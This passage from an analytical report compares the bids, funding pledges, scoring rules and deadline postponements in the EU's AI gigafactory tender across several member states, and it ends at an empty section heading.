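In its answers from before the call, EuroHPC JU described a possible solution in which a state makes a small commitment to an "antenna", a minor site on its territory that belongs to a full-scale gigafactory elsewhere. The EU could then decide whether to support it. The July specifications still allow purchases from smaller linked sites. Estonia, Latvia and Sweden might use this route, but only if their pledges cover a site at home as well as computing time bought abroad. The exact terms of their pledges are unclear.

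If Estonia, Latvia and Sweden cannot host funded sites, the EU would buy only from the Finnish site in Oulu. The project would lose no EU money, because the full €100 million for Phase 1 would go to Oulu. The other three countries could still buy computing time there and help Finland match the EU's contribution, but their own sites would have to rely on private customers.

#### The cost of spreading the chips

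The scoring gives the group a strong reason to concentrate its chips in Oulu. Under an annex to EuroHPC JU's specifications, evaluators scoring a cross-border bid for scale count only publicly funded sites that reach gigafactory size. If Oulu had 75,000 H100-equivalents and each of the other three sites had 10,000, the group would own 105,000 but get credit for only 75,000. It would receive 5 points for scale in Phase 2 instead of 25, which would lower its final score by 5 points.

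The Nordic-Baltic group could recover some of this loss on the impact criterion. EuroHPC says a bid can score highly on impact if it convincingly shows that working across borders strengthens several national AI communities. But impact is worth only 10 points in the final score, and a good single-country bid would also earn many of them. In a close contest, AION could gain more from a large single site than the group gains from covering four countries.

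Spreading the chips across sites also limits what users can do with them. ETN noted that linking several sites is not enough to train one model across them, because that requires exceptionally fast connections and a computing system designed for the purpose. The group would probably train its largest models in Oulu and use the other sites to run finished models, provide backup or handle smaller jobs.

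#### Nscale's role

Nscale's nationality should not disqualify the bid, because the United Kingdom is on EuroHPC's list of eligible countries. But Nscale could not be the Coordinator unless EU owners controlled it. Telia may be a natural choice for that role, since its largest shareholder is the Swedish state.

The rules on who may run the critical systems also limit Nscale's part in daily operations. Nscale could supply software and expertise to the Coordinator or the hosting entity, or perhaps set up an EU subsidiary to act as the hosting entity. It has experience with large sites from working with the Norwegian company Aker on a 230 MW data centre in Narvik. That site cannot be part of the bid because Norway is outside the EU.

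#### Other Finnish bids

Digital Watch reported that Nokia led a different Finnish proposal in 2025, to expand the EuroHPC supercomputer LUMI into a gigafactory. LUMI is in Kajaani, about 150 kilometres from Oulu. AI Gigafactory Northern has probably replaced that plan, although LUMI's operators could still work with the new group. Bull was also active in Finland before its agreement with ČRA. It is not a founder of AI Gigafactory Northern, so it may be involved in another project. It is unclear whether anyone is preparing a second Finnish bid.

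### Denmark

Denmark is the least visible of the five hosts. Companies proposed Danish sites in 2025, but it is unclear whether any of them has formed a consortium for the tender, or how much the Danish state is willing to pay.

A Danish site could also strengthen AI Gigafactory Northern. Denmark is a hosting state in the right lot, so the EU could buy computing time there without the doubts that apply to the Estonian, Latvian and Swedish sites. The group has not announced plans for a Danish site.

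If no Danish bid arrives, four host countries would remain for four contracts. France and Czechia have each pledged enough for one site in Phase 1, and Poland has pledged enough for one with some left over. The better of the two French bids would then have an excellent chance of a contract, provided it met all the minimum scores. A second Finnish bid could still take the last contract if Finland had enough money for both. Beating ÆTHER, the other French bid, may therefore matter more for AION than beating any foreign bid.

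### The Lot 1 bids compared

The table gives the announced plans. Costs are the promoters' or governments' own estimates, and the pledges cover only Phase 1.

| Bid | Sites | Planned size | Estimated cost | Host state's pledge | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AION (France) | Not published | 100 MW, later 1,000 MW | About €10 billion | €100 million for one French winner | Preparing a bid |
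| ÆTHER (France) | Two near Strasbourg | 42 MW, then 82 MW; more than 400 MW in the long term | Not disclosed | The same €100 million | Was negotiating to buy both sites in July |
| ČRA (Czechia) | Zbraslav, Prague | 77 MW or more; 100,000 H100-equivalents | About €4.1 billion | About €100 million | 26 MW data centre under construction |
| DL AI Gigafactory Poland | Silesia | Unclear | "Billions of euros" | €100–140 million for one Polish winner | Preparing a bid with a university partner |
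| Other Polish groups | Unclear; Wrocław is seeking a site | Unclear | €2.4–2.8 billion for a Polish site, according to general estimates | The same €100–140 million | One or two more bids likely |
| AI Gigafactory Northern | Oulu, Iru, Valmiera and an undecided place in Sweden | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Finland's amount unclear | Announced on 16 November 2026 |
| Denmark | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Amount unclear | No publicly known consortium |

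## Bids for the larger sites: Spain, Portugal, Germany, Italy and Greece

Spain, Portugal, Germany, Italy and Greece all chose Lot 2, the category for large sites. Lot 2 has its own ranking and its own budget of up to €6 billion, so AION cannot lose a contract to a bid from these countries. Their bidders are competing for up to three contracts, and their bids are due on 30 December 2026, five weeks before AION's.

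However, both lots belong to the same EU programme and share a reserve list, on which a losing Lot 2 bid could rank ahead of AION. Bidders in both lots also need the same chips and the same kinds of large customers. Multiverse Computing, ČRA's prospective customer in Prague, is also a shareholder in the Spanish bid.

### Spain

Six shareholders will own the company making Spain's bid. La Moncloa's *The President calls for public-private partnership* (2026), a statement from the prime minister's office, lists their stakes. The largest belongs to SETT, a state company that invests in technology, which is putting in €719 million. The last column shows what the others would contribute if they paid the same price per share.

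| Shareholder | Stake | Implied investment |
|---|---|---|
| SETT (Spanish state) | 47.99% | €719 million |
| Telefónica (telecoms) | 15.67% | €235 million |
| ACS (construction) | 15.67% | €235 million |
| Banco Santander | 15.67% | €235 million |
| Multiverse Computing | 4% | €60 million |
| Government of Catalonia | 1% | €15 million |

La Opinión de Murcia's *El Gobierno aprueba la inversión de 719 millones de euros* (2026) also gives an estimate of about €235 million for each of the three big companies, which none of them has confirmed. Private shareholders would hold 51% and control the company. Its executive director is Francesc Fajula, who previously ran the Mobile World Capital foundation in Barcelona.

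On these figures the company would have about €1.5 billion of its own capital. The government expects a total investment of up to €5 billion, so as much as €3.5 billion would have to come from elsewhere, probably mostly from loans. Still, €1.5 billion is more than the €1.18 billion of computing equipment a large site needs to receive the full EU contribution in Phase 1. That should help the bid with EuroHPC's financial experts, who want to see committed investors.

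#### The state as shareholder and customer

The Spanish cabinet authorised SETT's investment on 16 June, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba una inversión de 719 millones de euros* (2026). The money comes from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. That month the cabinet separately authorised paying EuroHPC €300 million for services, presumably Spain's pledge to buy computing time.

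Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) gives different figures, with €200 million for the first phase and another €50 million from Spain for the second. VAT may explain the difference, because states have to leave it out of their contributions. Without Spain's 21% VAT, €300 million comes to about €248 million.

A pledge of €200 million would match the EU's maximum for a large site in Phase 1. The additional €50 million is small compared with the €800 million that Spain might need in Phase 2, but France has promised nothing for that phase.

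The Spanish state would be both the largest shareholder in the gigafactory and one of its main customers. EuroHPC accepts public bodies as consortium members, but it also wants governments to keep their purchases open to any winner on their territory. SETT's investment supports one bidder, so a rival could question whether the state's purchase of computing time was independent.

The European Commission approved the joint venture in August, as The Corner's *Brussels approves Spain's proposal to bid* reported. The approval allowed the companies to work together but was not a judgement on the bid, which the consortium had not yet submitted.

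#### Móra la Nova and San Fernando de Henares

The main site is on the El Molló industrial estate in Móra la Nova, a town on the river Ebro in southern Catalonia. A second site would be in San Fernando de Henares, near Madrid. The Catalan government puts the investment at more than €3 billion, a figure that may cover only the Catalan site.

Lockwood puts Móra la Nova's initial capacity at 54 MW, slightly more than the 20–50 MW that EuroHPC suggests for the first phase of a large site. At the ratio Bloomberg gave for AION, 54 MW could power about 78,000 H100-equivalents, almost twice the minimum and more than enough for full marks for scale in Phase 1. The finished site should have 150 MW for computing, but it is unclear how much of that the consortium has secured.

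The Madrid site adds little to a purely Spanish bid because, as the smaller site, it would bring neither EU orders nor points for scale. The consortium would have to find private customers for it or justify it as a backup.

#### How far behind the bid is

In early August, the consortium planned to submit its bid in September or later, according to Infobae's *España presentará a partir de septiembre su candidatura* (2026). On 24 September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that the consortium was far from meeting the EU's deadlines. It is unclear how many weeks behind the consortium was or which part of the work was late.

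Later events support that report. The consortium had still not submitted anything by 22 October, though neither had anyone else in Europe, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria* (2026). On 17 November, five days after the original closing date, the Catalan government ordered its land agency to sell the consortium 132,000 square metres at El Molló, according to RTVE's *El Govern mou fitxa per impulsar la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026).

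A regional planning commission was due to vote the next day on a change to the local plan that would allow the whole project, and Segre's *Aprobada la venta del suelo para la gigafactoría de IA* predicted approval. EuroHPC would have accepted an option to buy the land, so the late sale alone would not have ruled out a bid in November. But without the two extensions, the consortium would have had to bid before the planning question was settled.

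Albert Dalmau, the Catalan minister of the presidency, wants construction to start in the second quarter of 2027 and the site to open by the end of 2028, according to Diari Catalunya's *Móra la Nova AI Gigafactory*. If EuroHPC signed the contract in the middle of 2027, the 18 months allowed for the first phase would also run out around the end of 2028, so the plan has almost no room for delay. Construction has not begun, whereas ČRA is already building its data centre in Prague.

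Local opposition could cause such a delay. On 15 November more than a thousand people marched between Móra d'Ebre and Móra la Nova against large energy and industrial projects in the countryside, including the gigafactory. About 250 organisations supported the march and called for a moratorium. An environmental group accused the Catalan government of speeding up the procedures before the effects on the area were clear. The government replied that the site would use renewable energy and recycle water. Protests alone would probably not stop the project, but a successful legal challenge to the planning change could make the opening date impossible to meet.

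Spain called a general election for 29 November, and a new government could review SETT's role. Withdrawing SETT entirely would be difficult because it supplies nearly half of the capital.

### Portugal

Banco Português de Fomento, the state development bank, is leading Portugal's preparations with public and private partners, according to ECO's *Portugal “mantém a vontade política” de apresentar candidatura ibérica* (2026). It is unclear who the private partners are or how much they would invest. This is the biggest difference from the Spanish bid, whose owners and their stakes are publicly known.

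The main site would be in Sines, a port south of Lisbon with good connections to submarine cables. Start Campus is already building Portugal's largest data centre there, though it is unclear whether the gigafactory would use any of it. The government has also considered a backup site, and ECO's *Candidatura ibérica à gigafábrica de IA* (2026) mentioned the areas around Abrantes and Lisbon as possibilities.

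In July the Portuguese government authorised spending up to €200 million on computing time between 2027 and 2033, the newspaper ABC Color reported. It can spend the money only at an EU-funded site in Portugal. The period is just long enough for the tender, since five years of payments would end on 31 December 2033 if the site opened on 1 January 2029. If it opened later, Portugal would have to extend the authorisation or buy less computing time.

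The government estimates the total investment in Portugal at about €4 billion. Even if all of that went on eligible equipment, the 17% cap would limit the EU's contribution to €680 million, less than the €1 billion available in Lot 2. The equivalent limit for Spain's €5 billion project is €850 million.

#### The grid connection

Portugal's most useful recent progress has been on electricity. On 26 November the cabinet declared the bid to be of "national strategic interest" and guaranteed it a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes (MVA) if it wins, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica*. The connection should supply roughly 250 megawatts (MW), because usable power is slightly lower than the MVA rating.

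EuroHPC expects a finished large site to have 150 MW for computing. Cooling and other overheads might add a quarter, bringing the total to just under 190 MW. The Portuguese connection would be large enough to supply this and leave room for growth. A government guarantee covering the whole project should also help the bid's score for power infrastructure. But the guarantee doesn't show when the connection would be ready, which matters more for Phase 1.

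### The proposed Iberian bid

Spain and Portugal have talked about a joint bid since the beginning of 2026, but as of 26 November they were still negotiating. In a memorandum signed on 6 March, the governments agreed only to explore the idea, according to La Moncloa's *Spain and Portugal explore a joint bid* (2026). ECO's *Candidatura ibérica à gigafábrica de IA assume um pólo em Sines* (2026) reported that the two prime ministers called for a joint bid on equal terms but described the work as exploratory and subject to change.

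In April, Gonçalo Matias, the Portuguese minister for state reform, said that Spain and Portugal would each host half of the gigafactory. The project was then expected to cost up to €8 billion. On 21 October, Economía Digital reported that the two countries had no agreement. Matias told ECO on 9 November that technical talks were continuing and that the political commitment still stood (*Governo garante que “projeto de gigafábrica está a bom ritmo”*, 2026). He also said that the stricter sustainability rules Spain was planning for data centres would not affect a joint public project.

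Each country has meanwhile kept preparing its own site. Europa Press' *El Incasòl venderá los terrenos para la gigafactoría de IA*, published on 17 November, described a Spanish project with a main site in Catalonia and a second near Madrid. Portugal's grid decision refers to a "Portuguese bid". The two governments could use this work in a joint bid or in separate ones.

#### How the EU's money would be divided

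EuroHPC's rules for cross-border projects largely determine how the money would be divided, though it is unclear whether the Spanish and Portuguese governments have agreed on a split. Two full-scale sites would each receive half of the EU's contribution, or up to €100 million in Phase 1 and €400 million in Phase 2. If Spain had 100,000 H100-equivalents and Portugal had 50,000, the Spanish site would receive two-thirds.

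An equal partnership therefore has to be larger than the lot requires. Two sites with 50,000 H100-equivalents each would meet the total of 100,000, but the bid would fail because neither site would be large enough. Two equal sites need at least 75,000 each, or 150,000 in total. This would earn 15 points for scale in Phase 2, compared with 5 for a site at the minimum, and the difference would add 2.5 points to the final score.

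A joint bid would also cost each government less. To receive the maximum EU contribution, Spain and Portugal would each have to provide €100 million in Phase 1, half of what each has reportedly pledged, and up to €400 million in Phase 2. But two separate winning bids could together receive more EU money than one joint project, which is limited to €1 billion.

The choice depends on how likely each country thinks it is to win alone. Spain has named investors and €1.5 billion of planned capital, so it has less reason to share. Portugal has a good grid connection but no publicly known private backers, so it probably needs the partnership more.

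#### What a joint bid would still need

Members generally cannot join a bid after 30 December, so Spain could not bid alone and add Portugal later. The six Spanish shareholders own all of the company, so Portuguese investors could join it only if someone sold shares or the company issued new ones. The two sides could instead bid as a group without a joint company, but then every member would be liable for the whole contract.

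EuroHPC allows a cross-border consortium only one site in each country. Spain plans two and Portugal has considered two, so a joint bid would probably have to leave San Fernando de Henares and the Portuguese backup site outside the publicly funded project.

### Germany

Germany wants a gigafactory but may not have a consortium ready to build one. An early plan for leading German technology companies to bid together failed, partly because SAP and Siemens showed little interest, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026). In July the news agency listed five candidates: Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Digits, Ionos with Hochtief, and the smaller companies Impossible Cloud and Blue Swan. Since then Hochtief has reportedly lost its partners, and Telekom has said it might not go ahead.

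#### Deutsche Telekom

Telekom has the strongest evidence of demand. In February 2026 it opened a €1 billion data centre in Munich with 10,000 Nvidia processors. (Telekom calls it an AI factory, but it is private and not one of the EU's 19 AI factories.) Reuters' *Bewerbung für Gigafactory* (2026) reported that customers had booked 30% of the capacity when the centre opened. Deutsche Telekom's *AI demand rises* (2026) reported that it was full seven months later, with Siemens and Daimler Truck among the users.

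On 9 November Telekom announced that it would spend almost €250 million to expand the site from 12 MW to 20 MW. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said customers had already booked the new capacity as well. These bookings should help Telekom show that German industry will pay for computing, although a large gigafactory needs more than seven times as much power.

The Munich site also gives Telekom the experience the tender requires, but it could not serve as the first phase of a gigafactory. Lot 2 requires 40,000 H100-equivalents at the start, and the site's 10,000 original processors would count as only 32,000 even if all of them were B200s, the best type installed there at first. The site's capacity is already sold, too. Telekom would need a new site, and it prefers Bavaria, where it says the authorities have been helpful.

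Telekom is prepared to invest €1 billion in a jointly funded gigafactory of more than 100 MW, according to TelecomTV's *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion*. In February Höttges estimated that a German gigafactory would cost €8–10 billion. On that estimate, Telekom's partners and lenders would have to provide €7–9 billion. It is unclear who the partners would be. SAP supplies software for the Munich site but was one of the companies that held back from the joint German bid.

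The estimate is about twice EuroHPC's €4–5 billion. Telekom's expansion in Munich costs about €31 million per megawatt, and at that rate a 150 MW site would cost €4.7 billion. The real figure would be higher, because the Munich expansion only adds a floor to an existing building, while a gigafactory needs new buildings and a much larger grid connection.

taz's *Digitale Infrastruktur in Deutschland* quoted Höttges as "somewhat disappointed" by the tender. He thought the public sector was guaranteeing too little use, and complained that operators would have to keep 60% of their capacity available for public institutions. He argued that these conditions together would leave expensive computers idle.

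His first complaint has a basis in the published terms, under which a large site would receive at most €400 million of public orders in Phase 1, or €80 million a year. The 60% is harder to explain, because the law gives public buyers computing time in proportion to what they pay. Höttges may have had in mind the first contract for large sites, in which 60% of the computing time bought by the public, rather than 60% of the whole site's, is for basic access and development tools.

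Telekom has not made a final investment decision. On 9 November it said it was in intensive talks with partners but would proceed only with reliable financing and a viable business model (Dauer, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom erweitert KI-Factory in München*). Peter Lorenz, who is in charge of the project, sounds keener. He said "we need the gigafactory" because Munich was approaching its limits, according to newmoney's *Handelsblatt*, a Greek summary of the German newspaper's reporting.

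#### Hochtief, Vodafone and Ionos

Hochtief, a construction company based in Essen, wants to move from building data centres to selling computing capacity. Hochtief and the cloud provider Ionos submitted a joint expression of interest in 2025. In October 2026, Hochtief was preparing a bid for a large site, talking to Vodafone and considering several locations, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bericht* (2026), which drew partly on Handelsblatt.

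At the beginning of December, Handelsblatt cited three unnamed insiders as saying that Vodafone and Ionos had both left the planned consortium. Presse Augsburg repeated the story, and all three companies declined to comment. The story conflicts with newmoney's October report that Hochtief and Ionos already seemed to be going separate ways. Ionos may have returned to the talks in between, or the October report may have been premature.

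It is unclear whether Hochtief will continue with other partners. Besides money, new partners would need to bring much of the operating experience, sales record and AI services that the tender demands, which Vodafone and Ionos could have supplied. Hochtief has less than four weeks to replace the two companies.

Hochtief's parent company, ACS, is a shareholder in the Spanish bid, so the group could have an interest in two competing bids for large sites. EuroHPC's rules require the two companies to prepare their bids independently. If Hochtief withdraws, ACS will still have its stake in the Spanish bid.

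#### Other German candidates and the government

Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, was considering its own bid in October. Its parent could probably finance a large part of a gigafactory, but it is unclear whether Schwarz Digits has chosen a site or partners. Impossible Cloud, from Hamburg, and Blue Swan, from Bavaria, would probably need larger partners to meet the tender's €200 million annual turnover requirement.

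The federal government wants at least one gigafactory in Germany. Its research ministry has encouraged German and other European companies to bid with a German site, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). It supported the idea of a joint national bid, but does not appear to have endorsed any of the separate candidates. The size of Germany's financial pledge is unclear.

### Italy and Greece

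Italy and Greece have both offered to host a large site, and companies proposed sites in both countries in 2025. It is unclear which consortia are preparing bids now, where they would build, or how much either government has pledged.

Lot 2 offers three contracts, so if each of the five host countries produced one good bid, two would lose. A joint bid from Spain and Portugal would reduce the field to four, and if no German company bid, three would remain. An Italian or Greek consortium that met the minimum scores would then have an excellent chance of winning, even with a fairly modest project.

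### The Lot 2 bids compared

The table gives the plans and pledges known by early December 2026. Costs are the promoters' or governments' own estimates.

| Bid | Members | Sites | Planned size | Estimated cost | Host state's pledge | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | SETT, Telefónica, ACS, Santander, Multiverse Computing, Catalan government | Móra la Nova; San Fernando de Henares | 54 MW at first | Up to €5 billion | €300 million authorised; reportedly €200 million for Phase 1 and €50 million for Phase 2 | Preparing a bid; land sale ordered on 17 November |
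| Portugal | Led by Banco Português de Fomento; private partners unclear | Sines, possibly with a backup site | Grid connection of up to 260 MVA | About €4 billion | Up to €200 million | Preparing a bid; grid connection guaranteed on 26 November if it wins |
| Joint Iberian bid | Spanish and Portuguese groups | Half in each country | At least 150,000 H100-equivalents if both sites are full-scale | Up to €8 billion | Spanish and Portuguese pledges | Still under negotiation on 26 November |
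| Deutsche Telekom (Germany) | Telekom; partners unclear | Bavaria preferred | More than 100 MW | €8–10 billion | Amount unclear | No final investment decision |
| Hochtief (Germany) | Hochtief; Vodafone and Ionos have reportedly left | Undecided in October | At least 100,000 H100-equivalents | Unclear | Amount unclear | Unclear whether it will continue |
| Schwarz Digits (Germany) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Amount unclear | Considering a bid in October |
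| Impossible Cloud and Blue Swan (Germany) | Separate candidates; partners unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Amount unclear | Named as candidates in July |
| Italy | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Amount unclear | Hosting state; bidders unclear |
| Greece | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Amount unclear | Hosting state; bidders unclear |

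## Postponed deadlines and bidders' doubts, October to December 2026

EuroHPC changed the tender's closing dates three times in October and November 2026. In the same period, people preparing bids told journalists that they doubted whether a gigafactory could pay for itself.

### Three postponements

Both lots originally had the same deadline, 12 November 2026. The dates then changed as follows:

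| When | Lots affected | New deadline | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported on 22 October | Both | 3 December 2026 | No bids so far, according to unnamed sources |
| 5 November | Lot 1 (medium-size sites) | 4 February 2027 | Time for states to finish their budgets and confirm their funding |
| 25 November | Lot 2 (large sites) | 30 December 2026 | Time for bidders to prepare |

*Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026), a Europa Press report published by Infobae, explains the first change. Late national commitments may also have contributed, since the new date would have given states until 22 October instead of 1 October to make their pledges binding.

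On 5 November, after a three-week extension proved too short, EuroHPC JU extended Lot 1 by another nine weeks so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and submit their commitments. It did not extend Lot 2, so the five countries hosting large sites had presumably confirmed their funding, while at least one of the 13 states in Lot 1 had not. It is unclear whether France was among those still to confirm.

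The third change came only eight days before the Lot 2 bids were due. ECO attributed the new date to EuroHPC, and El Derecho reported that it was meant to give bidders more time. Copies of EuroHPC's 5 November notice still show the old Lot 2 deadline of 3 December. The large-site bidders needed the extra time. The Catalan government in Spain had ordered the sale of the land only a week earlier, and no German company had committed to bidding.

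Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, called the first delay "very regrettable" when ECO asked her about it in Lisbon. She said projects worth billions required several countries and companies to work together.

Jan Kavalírek, who coordinates the Czech bid, was less forgiving, saying in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected delay did not look very professional and that Europe needed investment instead of more paperwork. His company, České Radiokomunikace (ČRA), needs the extra time less than most of its rivals because it is already building its data centre.

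### The voided submissions and the report of "no offers"

The notice of 5 November also voided all drafts and finished bids in the online submission system, for both lots. EuroHPC gave technical reasons. It had created new submission links, and bidders had to enter their bids again through those, including consortia in Lot 2, whose deadline did not change that day.

The call documents stayed the same, so a consortium could reuse its work. Bids submitted before the notice no longer count, so a consortium that had submitted early and missed the notice risked being left out. EuroHPC's wording covers submitted bids but does not indicate whether there were any.

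Europa Press's sources said on 22 October that neither the Spanish consortium nor anyone from the other countries had applied. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away. An early bid earns no extra points, and a consortium that waits can still improve its prices, add members and sign up investors. Having no applications by the evening of 12 November would have been much stronger evidence, but EuroHPC moved the deadline before then.

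The repeated extensions are better evidence of trouble, because EuroHPC had good reasons to keep to its timetable and probably would have if it had expected enough complete bids and firm national commitments.

### Demand for training

Companies had doubts well before October. In June, Kyriasoglou, Volpicelli and Hernanz Lizarraga reported for Bloomberg that uncertainty about demand and the timing of subsidies was threatening the plan. The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* described three companies' positions:

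- Deutsche Telekom would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand.
- The Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl, had lost enthusiasm because the tender was long and complicated. It was building its own data centre south of Berlin without waiting for EU money.
- Telefónica was considering a stake of only 10–15% in a joint venture.

These doubts did not always end in withdrawal. Telefónica's planned stake in the Spanish company is now 15.67%, and Schwarz's technology arm was considering a bid again in October.

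The fullest list of objections appeared on 30 November, when the news site Rapporteur quoted three people involved in preparing bids, whose names and consortia are unclear. The Bulgarian site Fakti summarised the report, as did RT's *El tropiezo de la UE en un frente* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making EU projects look bad, but its account of the main objections matches Fakti's.

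The bidders' main worry was that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own AI models. An independent study, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025), supports this concern. It found that only leading AI laboratories generate the very large workloads the gigafactories were meant to attract, and that Europe had just one such laboratory, Mistral. According to the study, a single laboratory was highly unlikely to keep a site busy, so it recommended serving many smaller customers instead.

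Mistral has since become a less likely customer. Besides its data centre near Paris, it announced a $1.2 billion investment in Sweden, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*.

However, the tender lets gigafactory operators earn money from inference as well as training, and EuroHPC's benchmarks test both. Telekom's AI data centre in Munich was full seven months after it opened, which is some evidence of demand for this mix. But that site started with 12 MW, a tenth of what EuroHPC expects from a finished medium-size gigafactory, and OVHcloud still had 110 MW free for new customers in October. Europe clearly has customers for AI computing, but it is much less certain that it has enough for seven more very large sites.

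Weak demand for training also makes the size rule harder to justify. Putting 75,000 H100-equivalents at one site is useful for training a very large model, which needs thousands of chips working closely together. Running finished models, known as inference, is easier to divide among smaller data centres. If most customers want inference, the rule forces operators to build a more concentrated site than they need.

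The Commission has responded mainly by stressing sovereignty. In the spring its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told critics that the plan was "not just about raw compute power" but about "sovereign compute", and that European industry wanted its data fully protected under European law. This argument may well persuade hospitals, ministries and some manufacturers to choose a gigafactory over an American cloud service, but it does not address the bidders' question about how many of them would pay, or how much.

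### How much the public money covers

The bidders also objected that the public contribution is smaller than it sounds. According to Fakti's summary, the 34% that the EU and the states can cover together applies only to AI chips, not to buildings, network connections, software, staff or electricity.

That list is partly wrong, because EuroHPC JU also counts software and fast networks as eligible equipment costs. The bidders are right that buildings, staff and electricity are not eligible. RT's version mentions "conexiones a la red", which could mean connections to the electricity grid, and those are not eligible either.

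The cost of the equipment also only limits how much computing time the public buyers order. Once they have paid, the operator can spend the money on salaries or electricity.

The bidders' conclusion is still sound, because 34% of the equipment cost is much less than 34% of the project's total cost. If computing equipment made up 70% of the cost of building a site, public orders could equal at most 24% of the construction cost. Including running costs would reduce the share further.

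The share backed by firm commitments is smaller still. A medium-size site can count on at most €200 million from the EU and the states in Phase 1, or 4–5% of the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC estimates for a gigafactory. For a large site, the figure is €400 million, or 8–10%. A consortium must therefore convince its banks that it could survive on private customers if Phase 2 never happened.

### The missing €4 billion and the next EU budget

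The third objection, that only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is firm, is correct, and EuroHPC does not dispute it. According to Fakti, EuroHPC says that "firm budget commitments" apply only to the first phase and that the second depends on the money being available. *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gave a similar answer on the day the call opened, saying it could not anticipate the next budget.

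These replies are accurate but leave the risk with the bidders. The size of that risk depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which EU leaders have not yet agreed on. The Commission proposed almost €2 trillion in July 2025. On 21 November 2026, European Council president António Costa proposed a smaller budget of €1.78 trillion, according to Fakti's *Kubilius*. Some countries want to spend less, while others want more for security, defence and regional development.

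The leaders discussed the budget at a special meeting on 26 and 27 November and will return to it in December, as Fakti's *Novakov* reported. They hope for a political agreement by the end of the year, but talks could easily run into 2027. Andrey Novakov, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, was still urging his country to settle its position by 15 January.

The gigafactories' €4 billion is only about 0.2% of Costa's total, so even a much smaller budget would have room for it. But every programme is competing for money. Costa's proposal would cut the Commission's planned spending on defence, security and space by about 30%, from €131 billion to €91 billion, even though many governments consider defence urgent. It is unclear how much his proposal would leave for gigafactories.

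An agreement in December would not release the money immediately, but it would give bidders some idea of their chances. Lot 1 consortia would have about five weeks or more to adjust their financial plans, while Lot 2 consortia would have very little time before 30 December.

### The complaint about a 50/50 split

According to Fakti, industry experts also criticised a requirement to split computing resources equally between training AI models and using them. They put actual demand at about 30% for training and 70% for use.

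The specifications do contain a 50/50 split, but it seems to be a different one. In Lot 1, EuroHPC JU plans to divide its first purchases equally between two service layers, technical access and finished AI services. A research institute could use technical access to train a model or to run one, so the split does not determine how much computing goes to training.

The split also applies only to what the public buys, so it would make little difference to the operator. Suppose public orders took 15% of a site's capacity, the upper end of OVHcloud chief executive Octave Klaba's estimate of their share of sales. If half of that went to training, and private customers followed the experts' 30/70 pattern, training would take 33% of the whole site, three percentage points more than if all customers followed that pattern.

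The experts may have misread the specifications, or their point may have become garbled as it passed from Rapporteur to Fakti. Either way, the service layers are not a serious obstacle to building a site around inference.

### Complaints about old specifications and slow construction

RT's summary includes three objections missing from Fakti's. Bidders reportedly considered the specifications out of date, the construction schedule to 2032 too long, and the original bidding period of two and a half months too short.

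The first complaint may come from a misunderstanding about the H100, an old chip that EuroHPC uses only as a unit of measurement. It makes more sense as a criticism of the minimum size. With Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, a consortium needs only about 10,300 processors for a finished medium-size site. That is roughly as many as Telekom's Munich site had when it opened, though Telekom's are much slower. 75,000 H100-equivalents may look modest by the time a site is complete.

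The original bidding period was 15 weeks, which was short for a project costing billions. The extensions have lengthened it to 27 weeks for Lot 1 and almost 22 weeks for Lot 2.

The year 2032 is harder to explain. Since a winner has 12 months for the expansion, construction would last until 2032 only if Phase 2 started around the beginning of 2031. Bidders may be assuming that the EU will be slow to provide the money, which would be a reasonable worry.

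### The revised timetable

EuroHPC originally expected to choose the winners by early 2027 and sign contracts in time for construction to start that year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. After the latest extension, El Derecho reported that the Commission still expected to decide in early 2027. This is possible for the large sites but optimistic for the medium-size ones, whose bids will not arrive until February.

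The table estimates when the first stages might open. The faster estimate uses EuroHPC's provisional plan from June, which left about 7 to 11 weeks between the bid deadline and the signing of contracts. The slower one assumes five months. Both use the latest opening date the contract would allow, 18 months after signature.

| | Original deadline | Lot 2 now | Lot 1 now (AION) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids due | 12 November 2026 | 30 December 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
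| **Faster version:** contracts | Late December 2026 to late January 2027 | Mid-February to mid-March 2027 | Late March to late April 2027 |
| First stage open by | Late June to late July 2028 | Mid-August to mid-September 2028 | Late September to late October 2028 |
| **Slower version:** contracts | Mid-April 2027 | End of May 2027 | Early July 2027 |
| First stage open by | Mid-October 2028 | End of November 2028 | Early January 2029 |

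The slower schedule seems more likely. EuroHPC set aside about seven weeks for the checks and evaluation, and it also needs a vote from its Governing Board and time to notify the bidders and prepare contracts worth hundreds of millions of euros. The tender has already missed most of its planned dates.

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that she expected the projects to start in about a year, or around November 2027. She probably meant the start of construction, since few winners could have a site running by then. A consortium that signed in early July and started building in November would have used four of its 18 months.

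EuroHPC probably has time for one more short delay. In Lot 1, the slower timetable leaves almost six months before the current EU budget ends on 31 December 2027. A legal challenge from a losing bidder could use up much of that time.

It is unclear whether EuroHPC will announce the two lots together. It ranks them separately, so it could choose the large sites first. If it waited for Lot 1, the winners in Lot 2 would lose about five weeks.

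### What the new dates mean for AION

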